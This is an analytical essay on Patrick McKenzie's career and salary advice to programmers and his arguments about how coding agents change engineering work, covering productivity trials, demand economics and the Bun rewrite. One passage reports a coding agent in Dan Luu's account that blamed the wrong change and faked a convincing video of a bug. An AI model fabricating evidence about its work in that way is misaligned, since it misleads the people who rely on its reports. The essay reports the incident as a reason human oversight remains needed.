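# Patrick McKenzie on how AI changes software engineering work and careers

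## McKenzie's career advice to programmers before AI

Patrick McKenzie is an American software entrepreneur and writer who has advised programmers on careers and pay since 2011, often under his online name, patio11. Since 2025 he has also argued that coding agents (AI programs that write and run software) transform engineers' work without shrinking their profession. That argument relies on a much older account of why companies employ engineers.

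McKenzie began as a salaryman, an office worker at a large Japanese company. He worked 19-hour days there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patrick McKenzie Explains Digital Money's Hidden Paths* (2024), before he quit to work for himself. By his own count, he has built four small software companies. He then spent some years at the payments company Stripe, and wrote in *BAM is now reader-supported* that he had moved from full-time employee to adviser. He now lives in Chicago after two decades in Japan. He writes Bits about Money, a newsletter on financial infrastructure, and hosts Complex Systems, a weekly podcast where he has shared many of his views on AI. He adds notes to the transcripts after recording, and warns on the podcast's website that guests may not agree with them.

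In the November 2026 essay *Multiagent coding is the future*, McKenzie disclosed that he consults on software development for Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI and owns a large stake in Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. He added that he holds no individual positions in AI companies. On his home page, he says he also makes small angel investments in startups. The hedge fund work came long after his career essays, so it bears on his later praise for coding tools but not on those essays.

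### Why companies hire engineers

McKenzie set out his basic argument in *Don't Call Yourself A Programmer, And Other Career Advice* (2011), published on the website of his company, Kalzumeus Software. He starts with the demand for programmers, writing that most software is used inside corporations for tasks such as tracking expenses, pricing insurance policies or flagging suspicious orders, and is never sold to customers. He says 90 percent of programming jobs involve this kind of software, but gives no source for the number.

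His example is an online form for travel expenses. In a company of 2,000 people, replacing paper with the form might save 5,000 hours of work a year, or two and a half hours per employee. If an hour of an employee's time costs the company $50, the form is worth $250,000 a year, even though any competent beginner could write it.

From this McKenzie concludes that a company takes on another engineer in order to finish some project that will add revenue or reduce costs. Elegant code and hard technical problems are not goals in themselves, and neither is freedom from bugs. (In January 2026, introducing a session with a coding agent, McKenzie repeated the point in almost the same words.)

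McKenzie uses the management writer Peter Drucker's distinction between profit centres, the parts of an organisation that bring in money, and cost centres, which are everything else. The partners of a law firm and the sales staff of a software vendor are profit centres. People attached to profit centres get better pay and more respect. Engineers usually work in an expensive cost centre, so managers keep looking for ways to spend less on them. McKenzie explains outsourcing as a company replacing expensive staff whose work it does not much care about with cheaper staff abroad, which he says no company does to the people who bring in its revenue. He advises engineers to transfer into the profit centre or leave the company.

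There is a gap in this advice. The programmer who wrote the expense form saves the company a quarter of a million dollars a year and still works in a cost centre, so creating value cannot be enough to earn good treatment. McKenzie partly concedes this when he writes that status in a well-run business goes to people who successfully take credit for raising revenue or cutting costs, even if they didn't do it themselves.

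McKenzie therefore advises engineers, in the title, not to call themselves programmers. To the people who approve budgets, "programmer" suggests a high-cost worker who types things nobody else understands, and he thinks anyone who adopts the label encourages them to plan to do without him. He points to Salesforce, which sold its product under the motto "No Software". He reads the motto as telling executives that they could fire half the programmers who maintained their internal systems. He tells his readers that engineers are themselves "in the business of unemploying people" and can hardly object when somebody does it to them.

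McKenzie advises engineers to describe themselves by results instead. He cites a man whose professional biography said he wrote the billing code that 97 percent of Google's revenue passed through. Someone who made a database faster should be able to explain what that did for the business, in terms the chief financial officer or a bright eight-year-old could follow. McKenzie ranks this kind of communication above every other professional skill. He ranks programming languages very low, since a good engineer picks up a new one in a few weeks. McKenzie once wrote a one-off project in Ruby at a company that used Java. It made the company $30,000, and his boss never asked what language it was in.

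McKenzie presents this advice as what he worked out from his own experience over about ten years, not as a definitive guide.

### The economics of a pay rise

Even if an engineer's worth to a company is the revenue he adds or the costs he cuts, his salary may be far from that amount, because it depends on a negotiation that often lasts under five minutes. McKenzie wrote about that negotiation in *Salary Negotiation: Make More Money, Be More Valued* (2012), his most widely read piece.

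McKenzie first explains why an employer can usually pay more than its first offer. A candidate thinks of a $60,000 salary as a $60,000 expense, so asking for $65,000 feels like taking $5,000 from somebody. The employer looks at the fully loaded cost, which adds payroll taxes, health insurance, retirement contributions and other costs, and which McKenzie puts at 150 to 200 percent of salary. A few thousand dollars is a small part of that total. It matters even less to the manager negotiating the offer, whom McKenzie calls Bob, because Bob is spending his department's budget and gets little reward for saving $5,000 of it. A more expensive subordinate may even help him ask for a larger budget next year.

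McKenzie gave another reason in *How to negotiate your salary package*, a May 2025 podcast episode in which he read the essay and added new comments. Large companies often give a manager a number of people to hire, or "headcount", rather than a team budget in dollars. As long as each salary is within the company's band for the job, nobody above the manager cares where in the band it falls.

For the candidate, a small increase in salary has lasting effects. Later percentage raises apply to the higher salary, the employer's retirement contribution rises with it, and the next employer may use it as a starting point. McKenzie reckons that an extra $5,000 a year is worth close to $100,000 before tax over ten years. That looks too high, since ten payments of $5,000 come to $50,000, or about $57,300 with raises of 3 percent a year. To reach $100,000, the extra amount would have to grow by nearly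 15 percent a year. That could happen to someone who changes jobs often and gets an increase over the previous salary each time, but it is not typical. His estimate that an extra $15,000 a year is worth more than $100,000 after tax is more plausible. With the same 3 percent raises, it comes to about $172,000, or $112,000 after tax at 35 percent.

The candidate's leverage comes mostly from timing. McKenzie tells readers not to discuss money until someone with the power to hire has agreed in principle to hire them. By then the company has spent thousands of dollars of its engineers' time on interviews, and it would have to start again with someone else. In the 2025 notes he adds that the manager badly wants to stop recruiting at this point, because an open position takes time from the work on which the company actually judges him. Information also gives the candidate leverage. For example,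 a candidate who has heard that the job stood vacant for six months can ask what another six months would cost. A candidate who does not need the job can walk away, which is why McKenzie warns against ever saying "I need this job because…".

In one of his sample dialogues, an employer offers $80,000. The applicant calls the figure interesting and asks whether it can move. The manager thinks he can get $84,000 approved, but no more. Without accepting or refusing, the applicant asks how much vacation the job includes. Told that it is 20 days, he says he could compromise on $84,000 if he had 24 days, and the manager agrees.

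Four days' pay at the new salary is worth about $1,300, based on 260 working days a year, so the applicant has gained roughly $5,300 a year. By McKenzie's rule of thumb, he would have cost the company $120,000 to $160,000 at the opening salary, and the extra $4,000 adds about 3 percent to that. He gave up nothing in his "compromise", since the manager had already offered $84,000.

Two of McKenzie's rules are weaker than he makes them sound. One is never to name a salary figure first. Fortune's *Salary negotiation* (2012) quoted two career advisers who gave the same rule, but it then told readers who dread the resulting stand-off that there were better alternatives. McKenzie allows an exception for someone whose old salary dates from a boom, because mentioning it would raise the offer. But anyone who opens with a high, believable figure can get the same effect, which psychologists call anchoring.

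The other rule is that negotiating never makes a worthwhile offer worse. If a company withdraws its offer when the candidate asks for more, McKenzie says nobody should want to work there. No bad outcome can count against the rule, because any offer that is withdrawn is treated as not worthwhile. That is reasonable comfort for an engineer with other offers, and McKenzie said he was writing in a seller's market. But a candidate with no other offer would still have lost the job.

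The evidence that the advice works consists of letters from readers. On his home page, McKenzie puts the total of the raises they credit to the essay at more than $15 million. Some people evidently gained a good deal, but it's unclear how often the method works, because people who asked and got nothing have little reason to write, and some of those who got more money might have done so without the essay. The advice is still in demand. In *2025 in review, with Sammy Cottrell*, Cottrell, who is McKenzie's producer, named the reading of the essay as the podcast's most popular episode of 2025. McKenzie had said in that episode that some of the essay's salary figures were stale, but that even in the current hiring market he "would not change a word" of the advice.

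### Kreinin's reply

Yossi Kreinin, then the lead chip architect at a billion-dollar company, responded to McKenzie's 2011 essay in *Do call yourself a programmer, and other career advice* (2013). He agreed with much of it, especially the importance of communication, but he also raised serious objections, which he attributed to having had a different career.

Kreinin first argues that if McKenzie is right that most programmers write dull internal software for managers who see them as a cost, a programmer might do better to join the minority of firms that sell software. There, his work is close to how the company makes its money, and programmers can rise to the top. McKenzie cannot easily reply that such jobs are out of reach, because he says in the same essay that young engineers overrate their competition and that many working senior engineers could not pass a trivial programming test. If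 so, Kreinin argues, a capable person can get into a software company, and working elsewhere is a matter of preference.

McKenzie's advice about labels can backfire at a software company. Kreinin, who hires programmers, suspects that candidates whose résumés are full of revenue gains and cost savings are claiming credit for other people's work. He adds that such figures are hard to establish honestly, even when the gains are real.

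He also argues that McKenzie's best example, the programmer who wrote Google's billing code, shows the value of a rare technical skill, not of a talent for describing it in business terms. He believes this programmer was Ron Garret, who came to Google from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Garret had studied security and cryptography shortly before, and he designed the system to withstand even a dishonest employee with full access to the machines.

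Kreinin's last objection is about loyalty. McKenzie tells engineers that they will move on in about three years and that their co-workers are not usually their friends. Kreinin finds this a little circular, since people who expect to leave do not form the ties that would make them stay. He had spent more than a decade in one job. He learned much of what he knew about chip design from colleagues who shared their biggest ideas with him only after years of trust, and he thought he had become worth more to his employer than any other firm would pay a newcomer.

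McKenzie and Kreinin agree more about employers than the titles of their pieces suggest. McKenzie recommends working near a profit centre, and joining a software company is one way to do that. They disagree about what an engineer is selling. McKenzie imagines a buyer who wants a business result and cannot judge code, so the engineer has to explain the work in business terms, while Kreinin imagines a buyer who is an engineer and can recognise skill. Each is probably right about the employers he knows. Neither offers statistics, and Kreinin says he has none on which approach works better.

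If companies pay engineers for results, engineers could keep their jobs even if a machine took over writing code. That is harder to argue if companies pay for technical skill, although the skill Kreinin admired in Garret was in designing the system rather than typing the code.

### Terms

McKenzie's later writing assumes readers know the terms "large language model" and "coding agent". A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code that produces both in response to instructions. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or Codex, is a program that uses an LLM to work towards a stated goal by reading files, writing code, running commands and correcting its own errors. The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as a harness around the model that gives it tools to use.

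Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain-language requests, often without reading the code. McKenzie dislikes the term and said in December 2025 that people should burn it with fire. In his November 2026 essay, he granted that it had encouraged people to experiment, but complained that it had also convinced engineers and outsiders that the tools could only make toys.

Greenfield work is building a new system, and brownfield work is changing a large existing one. In code review, another engineer reads and approves a change to the code before anyone uses it.

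## His own projects with coding agents, and a controlled trial

McKenzie came late to coding agents. In *Retrospective on 2024, with Sammy Cottrell*, he said early in 2025 that people had made a persuasive case that LLMs transform programming, but that he had written very little code in almost two years of sabbatical. He had signed up for Claude, Anthropic's LLM, only that week.

In June 2025 McKenzie interviewed Yoav Tzfati, who ran a three-day course in which complete beginners built web applications without looking at the code. In the interview, *How AI reshapes the craft of software engineering, with Yoav Tzfati*, McKenzie said he had not yet tried an agent himself, and he admitted to a bad prediction. Around 2016, someone had told him that people would eventually be able to ask a computer to "make me a game about birds" and get one, and he had replied that so short a sentence could not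 contain enough information to produce a game. By 2025 he thought that asking for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, with sharks and water added, would work more or less the first time. Tzfati said his students had basically done it.

McKenzie was right that the sentence contains too little information to describe a game, but the model can fill in the rest because it learned in training what such games are usually like. He soon saw examples of this in his own game.

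### A game in 25 days

McKenzie built IsekaiGame, a browser-based fantasy role-playing game, for a game design conference in early September 2025. In *Narrative, mastery, and character bleed in games, with Ricki Heicklen*, he said the work took about 300 hours over 25 days. It came to 200,000 lines of code and several hundred thousand words of story, most of them written by an LLM. One part, a murder mystery set during a plague, began as a chat with Claude about how an invented disease might spread. McKenzie then asked Claude to turn the chat into a design document, gave that to Claude Code, and had a first playable version within hours.

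When McKenzie left details unspecified, Claude Code filled them in with the conventions of the genre, even when he didn't want them. He gave it what was meant to be a complete list of things that could happen to a player, and it added experience points, damage and healing. He deleted them, it put them back twice, and he gave in. The first characters it wrote were bland stock figures, but after he supplied about ten pages on the gods and politics of his world, some of the writing was close to what he would have written himself. So a one-line request can produce a game, but probably a very ordinary one.

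The game was playable but unfinished. On the first day of the conference, anyone who won got an error page, because McKenzie had tested losing but not winning. He had to work out the winner from the server's records, and at first he announced the wrong team. At the end of December, the second act still had no closing encounter and the game had no final boss. McKenzie said that, as a former consultant, he saw "a $200,000 deliverable". Nobody bought it, so the figure is only a guess at what a consultant might charge.

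In January 2026, McKenzie reported a further improvement. Technologists he trusted thought that AI-assisted coding had become "discontinuously better in December", when Claude Code started using the Opus 4.5 model. Spending a month on the game had also made him more willing to use an agent on the business that pays his mortgage.

### Recovering failed payments

He described the result in "Claude Code makes several thousand dollars in 30 minutes", an episode published on 29 January 2026 that goes through one evening's session message by message.

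Most paying members of McKenzie's newsletter renew in January, and every January some of their card payments fail. A few of these members have decided to stop paying, and some payments fail because of a momentary computer fault and succeed on a second attempt. Others still want to subscribe, but their card has expired or their bank has blocked the charge as suspicious, so their payments fail until they act. McKenzie wanted to email these members a direct link to a page where they could enter new card details. To do this, he had to connect his own software, the publishing platform Ghost, the payment processor Stripe and the email service Postmark. He had estimated the work at one to three full days and put it off for years.

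His opening request was three short paragraphs. He asked Claude Code to find payments that had failed in the past 30 days and not recovered, leave out anyone who had cancelled, list the remaining customers on a web page and prepare an email to them. The only technical name he gave was for existing code that Claude Code had extended a few weeks earlier to send renewal reminders. The agent looked for the file under the wrong name, searched more widely and found it. It then wrote 809 lines of code in seven files in less than five minutes.

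The link was harder because McKenzie wanted it to log members in to Ghost automatically. He asked whether Ghost could do that, adding that it probably could not. Claude Code searched old forum posts, bug reports and Ghost's source code. In about five minutes it found a route for creating one-time login links, which Ghost had opened to programs like his in October 2024. McKenzie thought the search would have taken a person an hour. The link worked, but it took people to a list of essays instead of their payment details. Claude Code's first guess at a better address failed, and McKenzie edited the address by hand to find one that worked.

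He also worried that the list might include people whose subscriptions had lapsed long ago, whom he did not want to bother. Claude Code read Stripe's documentation and inferred that his account retried failed cards for about two weeks and then cancelled, so everyone on the list should be a recent case. But his account was so old that it still made three attempts on a fixed schedule. The agent could not see this because McKenzie had chosen not to give it credentials that could move money. He looked up the settings himself and asked it to check the dates. All the failures were from the last 15 days, so Claude Code was right that the cases were recent, though partly wrong about how the account retried cards.

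McKenzie made the security decisions. He let the agent run low-risk commands freely, inspected most of the others, and rejected the mode that lets it run anything without asking. He did let it operate his development machine, which he had deliberately given less power than the rest of his business. He was less careful than the agent with the key to his Ghost account. Claude Code had kept the key out of the stored code so that a thief who copied the code would not also get the key. McKenzie told it to store them together, as programmers commonly did when he built the system 14 years earlier, because he had no secure place for the key and did not want to build one that night. The agent complied without arguing. Storing them together may be a reasonable risk for a small newsletter, but judging that requires knowing what a thief could do with the key.

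McKenzie sent the emails shortly before recording the episode, and about $500 had come in by the end of the recording, so the "several thousand dollars" in the title was still an expectation. He thought the total would probably cover his February mortgage payment. He had also switched on Stripe's newer retry system, which can collect money without any email, so some of the payments might have come in without the new code.

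Taking half an hour instead of one to three working days would be a speed-up of 16 to 48 times. That figure is too high, because the half hour leaves out the earlier session on renewal reminders, which gave Claude Code a pattern to copy, and 15 minutes that McKenzie later spent making the emails automatic. The one to three days is also a guess, since he never did the work without Claude Code.

The session is better evidence for his older argument that engineers are there to raise revenue or cut costs, which he now calls "the only two goals". Writing the code was the easy part, and McKenzie's knowledge of payments exposed the problem. He had worked at Stripe, so he knew that if only 92 of 100 members renew, some of the other eight probably meant to pay. An owner would naturally assume that all eight had lost interest. He says large companies lose far more money in the same way, because their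 payments teams get almost no engineering time.

McKenzie's session shows that an experienced engineer who knows what he wants can get a working system in an evening while giving it half his attention. But he chose which session to publish, so it is little evidence of how often such sessions go badly. It also can't show how long he would have taken without the agent, which would take an experiment to find out.

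### METR's trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled trial at METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and dangers of AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

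Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined which tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks they could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in the first half of 2025. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

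Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer on average when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a 39 percent saving, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

These developers' forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6. They recorded the actual times themselves, although McKenzie later described the times as recorded automatically. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to judge because it means imagining the same job done the other way.

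Becker and colleagues studied screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. The researchers found support for five of 21 possible explanations, including the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them, but they warn that this evidence is only suggestive.

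An earlier trial found a speedup instead. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested 96 engineers at Google and estimated that AI cut the time they spent on a complex task by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. Both results can be right, since the Google trial was a laboratory study of a single task, while METR's developers were working on their own projects, where they already knew much of what an AI tool could tell them.

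METR randomly chose which tasks could involve AI, so it could attribute the extra time to AI. Nobody can do that from a single session like McKenzie's. But the result is an average for 16 people using early-2025 tools on code they knew unusually well. Becker and colleagues say AI might save a lot of time on small greenfield projects.

### McKenzie and Becker on the result

While building his game in the summer of 2025, McKenzie discussed the trial with Joel Becker, one of its two lead authors, in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. He did not dispute the result, but he gave reasons to expect better results in other settings or later. He first pointed out that METR had tested brownfield work, where the existing system limits what an engineer can change. In his own greenfield work, he found the speed-up in the first few weeks "unreal". But he also said that the vast majority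 of programming is brownfield, so his experience gives little support to a claim about the whole profession. A stronger reason to expect better results is that few engineers know their code as well as the developers in METR's trial did.

He also argued that agents had existed for only about nine months, and that both the tools and their users would improve. His prediction about the tools was better supported than the one about users. The trial gives little support to the latter, since developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

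McKenzie then suggested that much of the work of correcting the AI's code had been getting it to match house style, the conventions each project expects its code to follow. LLMs are good at imitating style, so he thought this could improve quickly. Becker answered that "style" here includes whether the parts of a program communicate in the right way, which affects how well the software works. He found McKenzie's idea plausible but wanted it tested, because he too had expected AI to speed the developers up.

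McKenzie also described a task of his own that he had predicted would take eight hours but took 37 minutes with AI. Becker joked that he now had "some reason to doubt your self-reports", and added that he doubted his own too. The joke is fair, because timestamps can confirm the 37 minutes but the eight hours was a forecast. McKenzie had already wondered whether the new way of working was lulling him into a false sense of security, and he called the example an anecdote. Still, AI could only have slowed him down if the task would have taken less than 37 minutes by hand. That would mean he had overestimated it by a factor of 13, which is unlikely for an engineer of his experience. So AI probably saved him time on that task, but it's unclear how much.

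### Measurements since the trial

In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for those ten and 4 percent for the newcomers. Both estimates were uncertain enough to allow for a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

The true savings were probably larger, because the experiment was losing the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those asked said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. METR calls its data "only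 very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect had grown, and is changing the experiment's design.

Some developers in the first trial said AI simply made the work take less effort, so a reluctance to work without it does not prove that it makes developers faster. TFD (2026), a blogger who reanalyzed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated the overall speed-up at 6 percent. The estimate was 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

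Meanwhile the tools had improved a great deal. METR also measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives this figure as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Real work is messier than METR's test tasks, so engineers did not become 12 times faster. But the 2025 slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools, and experienced developers very probably do work faster with AI now, though how much faster is still uncertain.

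The largest estimates come from methods that have no comparison group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an LLM to judge how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff members would have taken without AI. The estimated speed-ups ran from about 1.5 to 13 times, which the paper treats as a rough upper limit. Epoch AI, a research group that has made similar estimates, explains that without AI, engineers would have built less, or something different, rather than the same things by hand. McKenzie's work on his payment system is an example. He had left it undone for years before spending half an hour on it with Claude Code, so he gained the recovered money rather than one to three days of his time.

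METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even those figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains.

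Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, based his estimate on the amount of code written instead of on self-reports. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of a researcher there, though others at METR disagree. His conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47 percent more lines for each hour of work they had forecast, but they took longer to finish. Since developers can write more code without finishing sooner, the 200,000 lines of McKenzie's game are poor evidence of productivity.

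## The argument that AI will increase demand for engineers

A company whose engineers work faster can employ fewer of them, or it can build more. McKenzie expects companies to build so much more that they will need at least as many engineers as before. In his June 2025 conversation with Tzfati, he said he often met people early in their careers who feared that AI would reduce demand for engineers, lower salaries and shut out anyone not yet in the industry. He was "broadly optimistic" on all three points. He said total software employment does not decrease "in most worlds that I envision."

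By January 2026 McKenzie was predicting that the field would grow "over all reasonably long timescales" that he could foresee. That prediction allows for a few bad years, while his June one allows for some futures in which employment falls. Neither includes a number or a date, so both would be hard to prove wrong, though the reasoning behind them is easier to test.

### The project list

McKenzie told Tzfati that every quarter the largest engineering firms list everything they could do with infinite time, then draw a red line where they run out of staff. Almost everything is below the line. He argued that if engineers became a hundred times more effective, these firms would do more of the list rather than need a hundred times fewer engineers, and that there would always be something below the line because people always want new things. A small example of work below the line is his own emails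 about failed payments, which he put off for years.

Willison (2024) had made much the same argument a year earlier. He wrote that demand for custom software had exceeded supply almost since the invention of computers, and he expected demand to increase massively if LLMs lowered the price.

A long list of unbuilt projects shows that companies want more software, but not how much they would pay for it. By McKenzie's account of why companies hire, a project has to pay for itself. Suppose a project would bring in $50,000 but take an engineer a year, at a cost of $200,000. The company is right not to build it. If AI cuts the work to a month, the cost falls to about $17,000 and the project is worth doing. But the company now needs twelve such projects to keep one engineer busy for a year, and the argument depends on whether it has them.

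### The Jevons paradox

In January 2026, McKenzie compared his reasoning to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, writing about steam engines and Britain's use of coal. McKenzie applies the idea to engineers' work, arguing that technology that makes engineers vastly more powerful also makes them more valuable, so businesses find more uses for them.

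Greater efficiency does not always have this effect, and McKenzie does not state the condition under which it does. A simple illustration, which is not his, supplies one. Suppose engineers become *A* times as productive and the price of software falls in proportion, to 1/*A* of what it was. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If *e* is the same at every price, customers buy *A*^*e* times as much software. Each engineer now produces *A* times as much, so the number of engineers needed changes by a factor of

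*A*^*e* ÷ *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1).

With McKenzie's hundredfold gain, the results are:

| Elasticity (*e*) | Software bought | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | a tenth as many |
| 1 | 100 times as much | the same number |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10 times as many |

Employment grows only if *e* is greater than 1, meaning that customers spend more on software in total after its price falls. If *e* is 0.5, they buy ten times as much software and nine in ten engineers lose their jobs. McKenzie gives no estimate of *e*. The value of *e* probably also changes as the price falls, since a business might eagerly buy the first few programs it wanted and care much less about the thousandth.

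The illustration also assumes that every project still needs an engineer. Suppose *e* is 1.5, but agents can do 95 percent of projects without one. The other 5 percent would need half as many engineers as all projects did before, even with a thousand times as much software in the world.

Tzfati's course for beginners shows how this could happen. One of his students, a video producer, built a program that splits a screenplay into shots and draws a storyboard. McKenzie guessed that it would have taken him two weeks to write, and he said that such tools would increase the amount of custom software in the world. They would, but the producer did not hire an engineer. (Tzfati, who is one, had prepared the project template and the instructions that Claude followed.)

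In a September 2026 essay that Willison quoted, the developer Laurie Voss argued that making software will still require people. Voss assumes that the costs of reviewing, fixing and running code will collapse, as the cost of writing it has. Someone must still find out what people want, define it precisely and make it pleasant to use. Each new program requires this work again, so Voss thinks it will become the whole job as the amount of software grows. This would keep people employed, though not necessarily people trained as engineers.

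### The compiler comparison

McKenzie's favourite evidence is the history of the compiler, a program that translates code people can read into instructions a processor runs. In August 2025 he called it the first AI that was supposed to put programmers out of work. Compilers made programmers much more effective, and over the next 70 years demand for programmers grew more or less exponentially. He expects demand to grow the same way if AI makes engineers much more effective, but expects little change in the existing trend if AI only makes their work more fulfilling.

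He is right that people have predicted the end of programming before. In the 1950s, computer scientists called this kind of translation "automatic programming". John Backus's group at IBM, which proposed the language FORTRAN in 1954, expected it to virtually eliminate coding and debugging. FORTRAN came out in 1957 and spared programmers from writing most machine instructions by hand, but they still had to write their programs in FORTRAN and debug them. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas remarked that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the ones then available.

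This history is weaker evidence about jobs. Computers became much cheaper and more common over the same 70 years, which would have increased demand for programmers even with poor compilers. Growth in the profession shows that compilers did not destroy it, but not how much of the growth they caused.

Compilers also left people to decide what to build and to write the program, whereas agents take over part of both tasks. Claude Code wrote most of the code in both of McKenzie's own projects and settled some of the game's rules against his wishes. Programmers kept their jobs after FORTRAN because they still did most of the work, so the comparison becomes less reassuring as agents do more of that work.

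McKenzie gave a better version of the argument when Tzfati predicted that people would stop looking at code. He argued that an engineer can stop reading code and still be an engineer. Engineers can already spend a whole career in Silicon Valley without seeing assembly language, the human-readable form of machine instructions, and no sensible person thinks less of them for it. Senior engineers also read less code as they advance. They discuss goals and designs with their staff, then judge the result by whether the system runs without errors.

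But engineers can ignore a compiler's output because it follows fixed rules and is very rarely wrong. Agents are less dependable. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking one in 2025 to find the change that had caused a bug. The agent blamed the wrong change and produced a convincing video of the bug, which it had faked in an artificial browser environment. Luu discovered this when he tried to reproduce the bug himself. As long as agents do such things, companies need people who can catch them, though that is a reason to keep some engineers rather than to hire more.

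### Tzfati's forecast

Tzfati agreed with McKenzie that people would want much more software, but doubted that engineers would keep doing the same work. In the June 2025 conversation with McKenzie, he predicted that AI would completely handle "a very large percentage of application development" within about a year and a half. He thought more complicated, low-level software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, would follow relatively soon after.

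Tzfati thought people would then do two kinds of work. Some would act like product managers, who decide what a program should do. Others would audit code in places where nobody yet trusted AI, such as a bank that has to satisfy its regulators. Once people did trust AI, the auditors would no longer be needed either. He was not sure that would happen, because it depends on technical progress in making AI do what people intend, and on psychology and society. McKenzie said only that he expected everything to take longer, and that Tzfati had probably thought about the question more than he had.

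The year and a half in Tzfati's forecast ends in December 2026. The forecast is hard to score because he did not say what percentage he meant, and development "completely done by AI" could mean two things. If it means that AI writes all the code, he was right about much current practice. In his November 2026 essay for Kalzumeus Software, McKenzie told engineers to "fire yourself from writing code or operating terminals" and pointed to the thousands of code changes agents produce at Stripe every week.

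Tzfati's claim was premature if it means that people have no part in the work. Luu built a system in which agents turn customers' support requests into proposed fixes, and his employer still has a person review every fix. The evidence in both cases comes from a few companies and enthusiasts, so it cannot establish a percentage for the whole industry.

### The Bun rewrite

The most striking test of both men's views is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun is low-level software, the kind Tzfati expected AI to reach later. Its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted to stop recurring bugs in which the program misused memory or failed to release it, many of which Rust's compiler can catch. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December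 2025, and he used a version of Claude that was not yet public.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimated that rewriting them by hand would take a small team a year, with no new features or fixes in the meantime. He considered that unrealistic and had planned to adopt stricter coding rules instead, but he completed the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026.

He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for errors, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

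At first the agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, so Sumner had Claude forbid those commands. He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When he found a problem, he changed the process that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Nobody could carefully read more than a million lines of changes in that time, so Sumner relied on the AI reviewers and on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. The tests did not need translating because they were written in neither Zig nor Rust. A Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), says the new version passed all the tests on six platforms before it replaced the old code. The team later found 19 things that had stopped working, and says it has fixed them.

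The Rust rewrite succeeded, but finishing it took much longer than the 11 days of rewriting. Anthropic began using the Rust version in Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) found traces of it in his own copy of Claude Code. Everyone else had to wait for a stable release. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, the developer Tero Piirainen lists a series of missed dates beginning with 7 July and counts more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Bun (2026) announced the release on 20 August, three months after the 11 days of rewriting. Allam (2026) reported in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* that the software company Trigger.dev had moved its own service to the new version by the end of October.

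Tzfati was therefore right that AI would soon handle complicated low-level code. But the old program already specified exactly what the new one should do, so nobody had to find out what users wanted. Directing the work also took unusual skill. Willison (2026) called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

McKenzie can also claim the rewrite as support, because Sumner would not have attempted it without AI. Plenty of similar work remains. In November, McKenzie pointed out that the IRS, the American tax agency, has been trying to move its main file of taxpayer records to newer software since at least 2001 and seems to have given up on finishing by 2030.

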